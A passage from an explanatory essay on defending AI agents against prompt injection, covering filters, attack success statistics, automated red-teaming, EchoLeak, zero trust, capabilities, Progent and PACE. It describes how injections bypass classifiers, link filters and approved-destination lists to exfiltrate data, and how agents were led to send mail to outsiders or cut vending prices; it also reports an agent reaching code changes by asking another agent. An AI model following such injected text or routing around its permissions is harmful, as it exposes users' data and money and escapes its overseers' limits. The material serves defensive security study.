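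The filter also protects only stored secrets, because it relies on the developer knowing in advance which strings must never leave the system. A fraudulent payment or a misdirected email contains no such string, and detecting one would require knowing which payments and recipients the user wanted.

Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells security testing, conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. But when they combined all the defences except the output filter, the layers kept all three secrets safe throughout the run, which none of them had done alone. Although 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, the worst leak scored 0.10, and leaking even one secret would have scored at least 0.30.

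The other test concerns injections that contain no obvious command. Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, had a language model read a professional document and write an injection in the same vocabulary. In a financial report, for example, the injection might be an extra paragraph of analysis that recommends selling a stock. The attack succeeded if the agent adopted the attacker's conclusion. The study covered 3,510 trials on three small or older models, with these success rates:

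| Defence | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Spotlighting | 6.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Sandwiching | 8.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (a classifier) | 11.1% | 24.4% | 20.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 4.4% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

With no defence, Claude Haiku resisted every crude attack that told it to ignore its instructions, so a test using only those attacks would have given it a perfect score. Spotlighting halved the success of the camouflaged attacks on Haiku but had no effect on their success against Llama.

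Paraphrasing was the most effective defence. A separate model rewrites the document in neutral language before the agent reads it. This removes much of the authoritative tone that the injection depends on, but the rewriting model is itself exposed to the hostile text. Paraphrasing was least effective with financial documents, where 3% to 13% of attacks still succeeded. Pai did not adapt the attacks to each defence, and left open whether an attacker could write a financial injection that still works after paraphrasing.

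Like the false report about Project X, these attacks changed the agent's opinion without triggering a tool call. An agent asked for an investment recommendation has to let the document influence its answer, so marking the document cannot make the agent disregard it entirely.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An attacker can usually try again after a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after one hundred.

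| Attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The measured figures rise more slowly because the attempts are correlated. Some situations are easy to attack and fall early, while others resist repeated attempts. A simple model fits the figures well if no attack ever works in 37% of situations and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%. The expected figures are then 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, and they level off there.

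Another model fits just as well. Suppose each attempt has a 7.8% chance of success in 60% of situations and a 0.08% chance in the rest. The success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts are then 4.7%, 33.7% and 63.1%, almost the same as before, but the rate after 1,000 attempts is 82%. Measurements that stop at 100 attempts don't show whether a situation is safe or takes about a thousand attempts to break.

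### Newer models and automated attackers

Success rates have fallen since those figures were reported, and they depend heavily on what the agent is doing. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported on, gives separate results for different kinds of work. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

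Claude Fable 5 followed in June. Digital Applied (2026), citing the model's system card, reports a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, in tests that allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

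OpenAI attacks its own models as part of training them. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described using reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent before criminals did. *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a much larger effort. OpenAI trained the GPT-Red model to attack other models, using about as much computing power as in some of its largest post-training runs. GPT-Red earns a reward when an injection works, and the models defending against it earn one when they resist and still finish the user's task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

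OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on the same indirect-injection scenarios against an older model, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human attackers in 13%. Less than a year earlier, human attackers had outperformed the automated search in Nasr and colleagues' study. The tests were different, but finding a successful injection no longer seems to require a skilled person.

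GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that managed a working vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the machine, then used its best attack on the real one. The attack made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and scores above 97% on several indirect injection benchmarks. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability, so the model isn't simply refusing more requests.

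This is close to what Nasr and colleagues recommended. They argued that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't prepare a model for new ones. In computer vision, they said, the only training that produced real robustness kept generating new attacks, and even then the robustness covered only the kinds of attack used in training. The same limit may apply here, since the 0.05% measures resistance to the attacker that helped train the model. An average can also hide weak spots. GPT-Red's precursor found a type of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning, which worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. Its success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol is below 10%, which is a large improvement but possibly still far above 0.05%, and an attacker would choose this type. Chang and colleagues' rewritten attacks also sometimes worked on a cheaper GPT-5.6 model.

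Newer models have already replaced these, including the one that Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November. The rates will probably keep falling, as they have for the past year.

### EchoLeak

Companies seldom rely on one defence, but an attack can get past successive layers. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a real example. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. In June 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security revealed that an outsider could make it leak this information by sending a single email. The recipient did not have to open the email or click on anything.

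The attack had to get past several controls:

- Microsoft used classifiers to detect injections. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifiers let it through.
- Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, since a link can carry stolen data in its address. The removal rules missed a less common way of writing a link.
- Leaking data through a link normally requires a click. The attackers used an image instead, because a browser fetches images automatically.
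- The browser would load images only from approved sites. One approved Microsoft service could be made to fetch an address of the attacker's choice, and so passed the data on.

The email could sit in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about a related subject. Copilot then retrieved the email along with confidential material, and the model read both together. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

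Layers of defense aren't independent when an attacker can study them all and write one message to pass every check, so their individual success rates can't simply be combined. Four layers that each stopped 90% of attacks would let through only one in 10,000 if they were independent. Persuasive wording can't change a fixed rule, but some fixed rules still failed because they didn't cover every route by which data could leave.

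### Is a falling rate enough?

There is a reasonable case for relying on better models. Companies use email even though mail filters miss some fraud. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, who are probably the majority. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts on one mailbox may also attract attention. At a failure rate of 0.05%, an agent's own misunderstandings could easily cause more trouble than injections, and nobody demands proof that an agent will never misunderstand.

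But an attacker, unlike an ordinary mistake, seeks out the most damaging action available and can choose the type of attack, the kind of task and the moment. Counting live attempts can mislead. In the vending machine case, GPT-Red made its failed attempts in a simulation, where the machine's owner would not have seen them.

If each email were an independent trial, even a 0.05% success rate would produce about 500 successes across a million injected emails. But if the recipients' agents share a model, the same wording might fail or succeed almost everywhere, and an attacker can find out which before sending it.

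OpenAI's results give the most support to the optimistic view, but the company has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Narisetty and colleagues, who quote this statement, write that a defence that gives way under repeated attack "reduces incidents; it does not bound them". A bound would be a limit that holds even when an attack succeeds, such as giving an agent no payment tool.

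How much the attack success rate matters depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. If the agent drafts summaries that a person will check, the rates for the best current models may well be low enough. If it can send money or delete records on its own, one successful attack can do more harm than blocking thousands of others prevented, and even a very low success rate doesn't make that loss any smaller.

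## Zero trust applied to agents

Before agents existed, security engineers' main approach to limiting the harm from successful network attacks was zero trust, which drops the assumption that anything inside the perimeter is safe. A zero trust system checks each access request as it arrives and grants only the access the work needs. AI companies and governments now recommend this approach for agents. It limits what a hijacked agent can reach, but it cannot identify whose words led the agent to make a request.

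### From the Jericho Forum to NIST

The Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs formally founded in January 2004, publicised the idea under the name "de-perimeterisation". Its members objected to trusting a machine based on where it was connected, and to relying on a single fixed defence around a large network. John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust".

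Google built BeyondCorp, the best-known early example, in response to Operation Aurora, a 2009 hacking campaign against Google and other companies. BeyondCorp treats the office network as no safer than the public internet, so an employee in the office goes through the same check as one in a coffee shop. One component uses a device's software and security settings to estimate how far to trust it. Another combines that estimate with the user's identity and the rules for the application, then grants or refuses access.

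NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* followed in 2020. Rose and colleagues tell organisations to assume that an attacker is already on the network, and set out seven tenets, which they describe as ideals that a real system may only partly meet:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. The organisation secures all communication, and a device earns no trust from its place on the network.
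3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the fewest privileges that will do the job.
4. The policy that decides access is dynamic. It takes account of the requester's identity, the state of the device and other signals, such as the time and recent behaviour.
5. The organisation monitors the security of all its devices and trusts none of them inherently.
6. It checks identity and permission before allowing access, and keeps re-evaluating both while the session lasts.
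7. It collects information about its devices, traffic and access requests, and uses this to improve the policy.

### How a request passes through the architecture

Three components put these tenets into practice. The policy engine decides whether to allow a request, the policy administrator carries out the decision, and the policy enforcement point stands between the requester and the resource. When an employee opens the personnel database from a laptop, the request goes through these steps:

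1. The enforcement point receives the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
2. The policy engine compares the request with its records of users and their privileges, the condition of the laptop, the database's own requirements and reports of current threats. It then approves or denies the request and logs the decision.
3. If the engine approves, the administrator creates any credential needed for the session and tells the enforcement point to open a connection.
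4. The enforcement point monitors the connection. It closes it when the work is finished or when the administrator withdraws approval.

The policy engine can evaluate each request alone or consider the requester's history. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If the officer's account suddenly requests more than 100, an engine that keeps a history can raise an alert, even though the officer has permission to open all of them.

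Zero trust components send their instructions over a control channel separate from the one that carries the organisation's data, as the telephone industry eventually did with its control signals. This separates the network's own instructions from its traffic, but it does not separate the user's request from a stranger's email inside a language model.

### Adapting it to agents

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) applies these principles to companies that deploy agents. It asks them to assume a breach has already happened, to set permissions for each task and to protect an agent's memory from poisoning. The guide arranges its controls in three tiers, for organisations with different levels of maturity and tolerance for risk. The news site ForkLog reports that the lowest tier already includes these measures:

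- Each running agent has a unique cryptographic identity. It holds a secret key and uses it to produce proofs that other systems can check but can't forge, so a service can tell one agent from another and from the person it works for.
- The agent uses short-lived access tokens. These are digital passes, unrelated to the tokens of text that a model reads, and a stolen one soon stops working.
- The system denies by default, which means it refuses any request that no rule allows.

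The guide also adopts "least agency", an idea promoted by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice. While least privilege limits which resources an identity can reach, least agency also limits what each of an agent's tools can do, how often and where, according to jc-aiwiki's *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, a set of notes on the guide. For example, an agent that summarises email would not be allowed to send or delete it. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a newsletter article, counts how closely a person watches the agent as part of least agency. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton (2026), reduces the principle to granting an agent only the powers it needs to complete the task.

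The jc-aiwiki notes also describe a way to choose controls, by asking whether each one makes an attack impossible or only tedious. Rate limits and other controls that only add tedium lose much of their value against an automated attacker, which can keep trying with almost no effort.

Security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give similar advice in a joint paper, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026). They recommend keeping a registry of agents and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in it. Credentials should expire when the job is complete, and a central decision point should check every request.

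The agencies illustrate the last recommendation with a customer-support agent that relies on approvals it received at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent, and the old approvals let the attacker use sensitive account functions. The agencies don't expect their controls to make agents safe for every task, and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), by the French agency ANSSI and its German counterpart, also recommends limited access rights and human supervision of critical decisions.

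OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes how permissions can be tied to a task. When a user gives the agent work, the system creates a task token for that user and that running agent. The token records what the task allows. The agent's software exchanges it for narrower, short-lived credentials, each meant for a particular resource and action, so the company can refuse an exchange before the agent contacts the resource.

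### The Project X email passes every check

Suppose a company follows all this advice and a user asks its agent for the Project X summary. The agent is in the registry, has its own key and runs approved software in an isolated environment. The system gives it two 15-minute credentials, one to read the user's mail and one to send mail on the user's behalf. Staff often write to clients, so the policy allows outside recipients. The system refuses everything else.

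The agent fetches the recent emails, including the attacker's. The model follows the attacker's instruction and requests that the mail tool send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. The enforcement point holds the request while the policy engine checks it:

| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Identity | The proof matches the registered agent |
| Software | The agent is running the approved version |
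| User | A current employee started the task |
| Credential | It is genuine, unexpired and valid for sending mail |
| Permission | The agent may send mail for this user, including to outsiders |
| Behaviour | One email during working hours is normal |

Every finding is correct. The policy administrator allows the connection, the mail server delivers the message, and the log records that a known agent sent an email on behalf of a known user.

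The attacker only wrote an email, and the agent made the request under its own identity, so there was no access request from the attacker to refuse. Rose and colleagues note that an organisation can't impose its internal policies on outside parties such as general internet users.

The policy engine bases its decision on the requester, the device, the credential, the action and any recorded history, but not on what caused the request. It would therefore make the same decision about sending the same email to the same address whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted content. A filter at the boundary has the opposite problem, because it examines the text without information about the action that will follow.

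In NIST's 2020 document, Rose and colleagues warned that an attacker might trick AI and other software agents that manage network security into performing tasks the attacker had no right to perform. Anthropic also acknowledges that traditional access controls won't stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions. OpenAI similarly tells companies that a valid credential can give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised there.

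A policy engine that keeps a history would help against an attacker who tried to steal many emails at once. An agent that forwarded 500 emails in a minute would look abnormal, much like the personnel officer's account. But the Project X attacker wants only one email, and sending it would look normal because the agent routinely sends single emails.

### What zero trust does achieve

Zero trust didn't prevent this attack, but it limited the damage. The attacker could misuse one employee's mailbox for up to 15 minutes, but could not use the agent to reach the payroll system or anyone else's mail. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a worse case without such limits, in which a purchasing agent has broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts, and nobody reviews its permissions after deployment. An attacker who compromises one minor tool can then change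 contracts and approve payments.

Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that helps staff respond to technical incidents. The agent could read production logs, post in Slack and draft a report, but it couldn't edit or delete existing material. The worst outcome the security team could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted channel.

In November 2025, Anthropic moved the agent to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident, the agent found the cause and, because no human had arrived yet, asked another agent on Slack to write a fix. The second agent could submit code only for human review, and a person checked the fix before it went into production.

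This is one company's account of one agent, and no attacker was involved. But it supports Clinton's advice to limit what an agent can access instead of relying on what today's model seems able to do. It also shows that people who review an agent's permissions one by one can underestimate what the agent can cause. The first agent had no permission to write code, but it was allowed to post in Slack, where another agent could write code for it.

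Giving each agent its own identity also lets a company revoke one agent's access without disabling the employee's account or every other agent. Short-lived credentials expire even if nobody notices a problem. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. A credential already issued to another service may outlive the task, work already under way may continue after the credential is gone, and neither operation can recall an email that has reached the attacker.

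Fast containment matters because an agent can do its damage in seconds. Clinton cites a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, which found that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider.

Separate identities also make audits more useful, because investigators can distinguish an agent's actions from its user's. *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents*, a commentary on the guide, counts this among the controls worth keeping. But the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that a hijacked agent produces logs that look legitimate, which can delay detection. In the Project X case, a log of tool calls would show where the email went but not why. To learn why, investigators would also need a record of what the agent read before making the request. Even then, they might have to infer which of several emails influenced the model.

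### Lists of approved destinations

Clinton calls a list of approved network destinations the strongest control against prompt injection. All traffic leaving the agent's environment passes through a proxy that connects only to destinations on the list, and the agent cannot reconfigure or bypass it. Clinton argues that even if injected text takes control of the agent, the attacker still has to get the data out, and no approved destination belongs to the attacker.

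The list of approved destinations is an outward-facing perimeter. The proxy checks where data is going and then trusts the destination with it. This is reasonable for a company's own payroll server, which does not need to pass data to strangers, but less so for a service that relays messages or fetches web pages on request. EchoLeak used an approved service of this kind.

The Project X attack would get past the list even more easily. An agent that sends mail must reach the company's mail server, so the server has to be an approved destination. The agent hands the message to the server, which delivers it to the attacker. At the proxy, this looks the same as sending the summary to the manager.

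A list can also go out of date as services add features or administrators forget to remove old entries. Some attacks don't need to send data anywhere. When GPT-Red's injection made the vending machine agent cut a price, the harm happened inside the system, as it would if an injection deleted a company's records.

The list is still worth having, because persuasive text can't add a destination to it. An agent that can reach only two internal databases has far fewer ways to leak data than one that can reach the whole internet. The protection the list gives depends on what outsiders can do with the services on it. Clinton doesn't rely on it alone, and recommends that an email agent that also searches the web only draft external messages, for a person to review and send.

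### Are narrow permissions enough?

A defender of zero trust could reply that the company in this example gave its agent too much freedom. The user wanted one message sent to one manager, and a credential that allowed only that recipient would have stopped the attack. The company could also have removed the sending tool and let the user send the summary. Clinton similarly argues that a company that fears an agent will delete its production database should take away the delete function, so that no injected instruction can make the agent use it.

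This argument is strong for tasks whose limits are known in advance. It doesn't require the model to recognise an attack, and rules on individual tool calls can make the limits very precise. A company could tighten permissions until an attacker could influence only the wording of the summary, though that can still do harm, as the false progress report on Project X showed.

An agent's permissions can't be narrower than its task requires. Suppose the user asks the agent to reply to everyone who has emailed a question about Project X. Nobody can list the recipients before the agent reads the mail, so the permission has to cover any address that might turn up. An attacker can then become a permitted recipient by emailing a question about the project.

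OpenAI describes a similar problem with an agent that pays invoices. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it to avoid delaying the invoices. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a new contract. OpenAI's solution is to require separate approval for new commitments. The example involves no attacker, but a forged renewal notice could prompt the same payment.

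Critics of zero trust say it doesn't account for where a decision came from. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, proposes that the functions available to a model should change according to the data it has been exposed to. Under such a rule, the Project X agent could write to outsiders only until it opened a stranger's email. A policy engine can't apply this rule using only NIST's usual inputs, which describe users, devices, resources and threats. It also needs a record of what the agent has read, which some newer designs provide by attaching provenance labels to data.

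The recent guides state the need but mostly don't explain how to meet it. OpenAI says that untrusted content must not be able to authorise consequential actions by itself. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that agents should consider how trustworthy their data sources are when making decisions. This advice leaves the judgement to the model, the part of the system an injection is designed to mislead.

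Anthropic's review process comes closer, because its first question is what untrusted content an agent will read. But the reviewers answer it once for the whole agent, before it starts work. For the incident-response agent, the answer was "none", since it read only internal logs and Slack messages. Yet server logs often record text supplied by outsiders, such as the web addresses they requested. If Anthropic's logs do, an outsider's text could reach the agent through a source the review had classed as trusted.

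Policies in NIST's architecture can already take account of behaviour and circumstances. They could also take account of what an agent has read, if another component tracked it. Without that information, zero trust can stop an attacker from choosing the recipient only if the company can list the permitted recipients before the agent opens the mail.

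## Capabilities and per-call privilege rules

The Project X request fixes its recipient in advance, so capabilities and per-call privilege rules can both limit the agent to that recipient. A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants the right to use it. With privilege rules, ordinary software checks each tool call and its arguments against a list of what the task allows. Both work even after an injection has fooled the model, but an attacker can still misuse whatever rights the agent keeps.

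### Hardy's compiler

The classic argument for capabilities comes from an accident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that any customer could run, and customers could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used the programming language. It kept these in a file called STAT in the system directory SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory.

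The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The customer had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy calls a program a confused deputy when it is tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The compiler had its own authority and the customer's, but it could not specify which it was using. Security researchers use the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program has simply by running and that the system applies to every request the program makes.

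Hardy considered the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse the file name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler for each new one. The operating system gained a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. The rule for when a program could open a file grew until it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

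### Joining the name to the right

*Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1966) introduced capabilities. In its design, each running program has a list of the capabilities it holds. A program can copy a capability to a program it has started, choosing which access rights to include, and can later remove the capability, according to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Levy's history of capability systems.

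Under this scheme, Tymshare's compiler would have held a capability for STAT, and a customer who wanted debugging output would have passed it a capability for the output file. The customer had no capability for BILL and couldn't make one, so could not have passed one to the compiler. The compiler would have written its statistics with its own capability and the debugging output with the customer's. It would never have opened a file by looking up a typed name, so a customer could not have redirected its authority by typing one. As with the parameterised query, this protection doesn't depend on software detecting the attack.

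The capability systems that Hardy's team built were usually smaller than equivalent conventional systems, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms. The team had worried that capabilities would fill most of the computer's storage.

Saltzer and Schroeder set out general principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and Narisetty and colleagues apply four of them to agents. A system should check every access, grant the least privilege the job needs, refuse by default, and keep its protection mechanism simple. Narisetty and colleagues also draw on Anderson's 1972 description of the reference monitor, a component that checks access against a policy. It must run on every access, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify. In an agent, it belongs between the model's request for a tool call and the call itself.

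### A token for the manager

Suppose the program that runs the Project X agent uses the user's request to create a capability for sending mail to the manager, before the agent reads any email. The sending tool accepts the capability and a message body, and has no field for an address. The agent then reads the attacker's email, which tells it to send the top email in the mailbox to an outsider. The model may try to obey, but it has no capability for the outsider's address, and writing the address doesn't create one.

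A token that lets the agent email only the manager stops every attack that needs a different recipient, however persuasive the text and however many times the attacker tries. The remaining attacks use that token. A false progress report can still produce a misleading summary. An injection could also make the agent copy a private email into the summary, perhaps one in which the user complains about the manager, or send the manager a hundred messages. A single-use token would prevent the repeated messages, but no such limit prevents the other two attacks, because the agent has to be free to write the summary.

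The programmers of Hardy's compiler had already decided that debugging output belonged in the customer's file, and the compiler only lacked a way to express that decision. But an agent's model decides which capability to use, and for what, after it has read the attacker's text. If the model holds several capabilities, the system can limit it to the rights it was given but can't guarantee that it uses them for the intended purpose.

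### How Progent checks a call

Most agents request tools by name and write the arguments as text. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps this arrangement and places a reference monitor in front of the tools. The model still writes the recipient's address, so Progent isn't a capability system in the classical sense, but a rule can impose the same limit by allowing the sending tool only when the address is the manager's.

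Each Progent rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions on its arguments. A condition might set a maximum amount, list permitted recipients or describe a pattern that a file name must match. For every tool call, Progent does the following:

1. It finds the rules for that tool.
2. It tests the "forbid" rules, and blocks the call if one applies.
3. It tests the "allow" rules, and lets the call through if one applies.
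4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

When a call is blocked, the model by default receives an error message explaining why, so it can try another way to complete the task. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

A language model writes the rules. It produces the first set from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any untrusted content. Some tasks need more privileges later. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in a particular email. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The tasks on the list are to summarize the user's recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs tools that the rules don't allow.

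Progent handles such changes in four steps:

1. A model decides whether the latest tool call might require new rules. It sees the call but not the result, so text in the result can't affect this decision.
2. If the answer is yes, a model reads the result and proposes new rules. Untrusted content can influence this step.
3. A solver compares the two sets of rules. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy P′ allows nothing that P did not, and Progent adopts it automatically.
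4. Otherwise the change is an expansion, and it needs approval from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

The solver is an SMT solver, which checks whether any values can satisfy a logical formula. Here it searches for a call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

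In the example, adding the Slack tool is an expansion, and someone approves it. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, Progent automatically narrows the rule to that name. Then one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model that writes the rules accepts this instruction and proposes adding the email tool, that is another expansion, which the approver can refuse. The approver can learn from the solver's output that both changes add rights, but not which one the user wanted, and both requests came from text in an email.

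### Progent's results

With GPT-4o running the agent and writing the rules, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many tasks as before.

Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests, to imitate a careless user. This makes the low rates more impressive, but it also means that they depended on the model rarely proposing a harmful rule, not on monotonic confinement.

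In a separate test, the initial rules alone cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent had read anything. Writing rules this early suits AgentDojo because the user's request usually reveals which tools the agent will need. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, but the study assumed the reviewer would always reject a malicious address.

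Most of the failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules reduced the failure rate to zero. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them. It also warns that hostile text could lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver check addresses this second risk only if whoever approves the expansions judges them well.

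### A reproduction on a small model

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues of the security vendor LaunchSafe tested Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that both ran the agent and wrote the rules. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, paired them with all the injection tasks, and ran everything three times. They also wrote one adaptive attack by hand, which described the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step to try to get the model to add a rule allowing it.

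| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent with adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

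The adaptive attack succeeded less often overall than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that describing the action as routine made the injection sound less like a command, so the agent obeyed it less often. The 2.6% figure may therefore be due to a weak attack as much as to a strong defence.

The Workspace results show Progent's drawbacks most clearly. The agent ignored every injection in these tests even without a defence, so Progent had no attacks to stop. Yet Progent cut the share of tasks completed by about half and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues saw no comparable drop in completed tasks with GPT-4o. The difference may be that a weaker model writes worse rules, but the study didn't test this.

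This small study tested one defence on one weak model with a single hand-written attack. It supports the original finding that Progent stops most standard injections, but provides much less evidence about how well Progent would stop a skilled attacker.

### The gap in adaptive testing

More broadly, Narisetty and colleagues criticise how researchers test rule-based defences. Most of the headline results come from fixed sets of attacks that predate the defence. Filters also did well on fixed sets, until adaptive attackers broke them. Shi and colleagues did test Progent against three adaptive attacks, including an automated one, and attack success rates stayed between roughly 0.5% and 4.2%. But as of June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues knew of no standard, independent adaptive test that researchers had applied across these systems.

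Rewording an injection can't get a forbidden call past a fixed rule. An attacker could instead try to fool the model that writes the rules, as Narisetty and colleagues did. The attacker could also persuade a person to approve an expansion of privileges, or achieve the goal using only calls that the rules already allow. Narisetty and colleagues propose testing the last approach next.

These defences don't depend on recognising hostile text, so there is no particular reason to expect them to fail as the filters did. The third option is still a serious gap, because it works even if the checking software is perfect. Benchmark designers choose attack goals without knowing what a particular set of rules will allow, whereas a real attacker could start from the rules and look for the worst thing they permit.

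### Capabilities compiled from the user's request

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the first of these options. Its system, announced in October, uses ordinary software to create capabilities from the user's authenticated request alone. Nothing the agent reads or writes can create or widen a capability. Each capability can limit the purpose, resource, arguments and budget, set an expiry date, and restrict how far the agent may delegate the right.

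When the model requests a tool call, PACE locks the arguments so they can't change during the check. It then uses a description of the tool to work out what the call would do, and compares each effect with the capabilities. It refuses any operation that has no description. A second check traces possible routes from untrusted or secret data to the call. But when Li and colleagues tested the parts separately, the capability check accounted for most of the security.

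In tests against other defences on eight benchmarks and three models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 combinations of model and attack type, and tied for lowest in 14. On AgentDojo with GPT-5.6-Luna, it cut the success rate of the most effective attack type from 100% to 8.1%, while task completion fell only from 73.8% to 72.1%. The 100% is surprising because Chang and colleagues had found no successes among 40 standard AgentDojo attacks on the same undefended model. Choosing the most effective attack type probably explains some of the difference, but attack success rates also depend heavily on how researchers set up the test.

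Progent did badly in some of these comparisons. On the PASB benchmark, 62.5% to 80% of attacks got past it, compared with 0% to 5% for PACE. A rival team made these measurements, but they suggest that Progent's 1.0% on AgentDojo won't carry over to every kind of task.

Li and colleagues also ran an adaptive search, with up to 50 attempts per case. It succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE. With so few cases, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as about 11%. All 30 attack goals required rights that the user's request had not granted, so the search tested whether an attacker could get past the limits but not what harm an attacker could do within them.

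PACE's strongest proofs also don't cover the version used in these experiments, which can restore a call that the route check blocked, or repair a call and run it without a further check. Task completion fell by at most about three percentage points on the full benchmarks, but it fell from 66.7% to 33.3% on a small set of AgentDyn tasks.

### Agents that acquire new tools

Some agents write their own tools, load new skills and start other agents. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a runtime for these agents. The runtime is the software layer between an agent and the computer's resources. The central rule is that being able to see a tool doesn't give an agent the right to use it. The runtime checks capabilities when code tries to reach a file, network service or other resource, so a tool the agent has just written gets the same check as any other. An agent can't pass on rights it doesn't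 have. Human approval can't substitute for a missing capability, and a separate limit for the current task can block actions that the agent's capabilities would permit.

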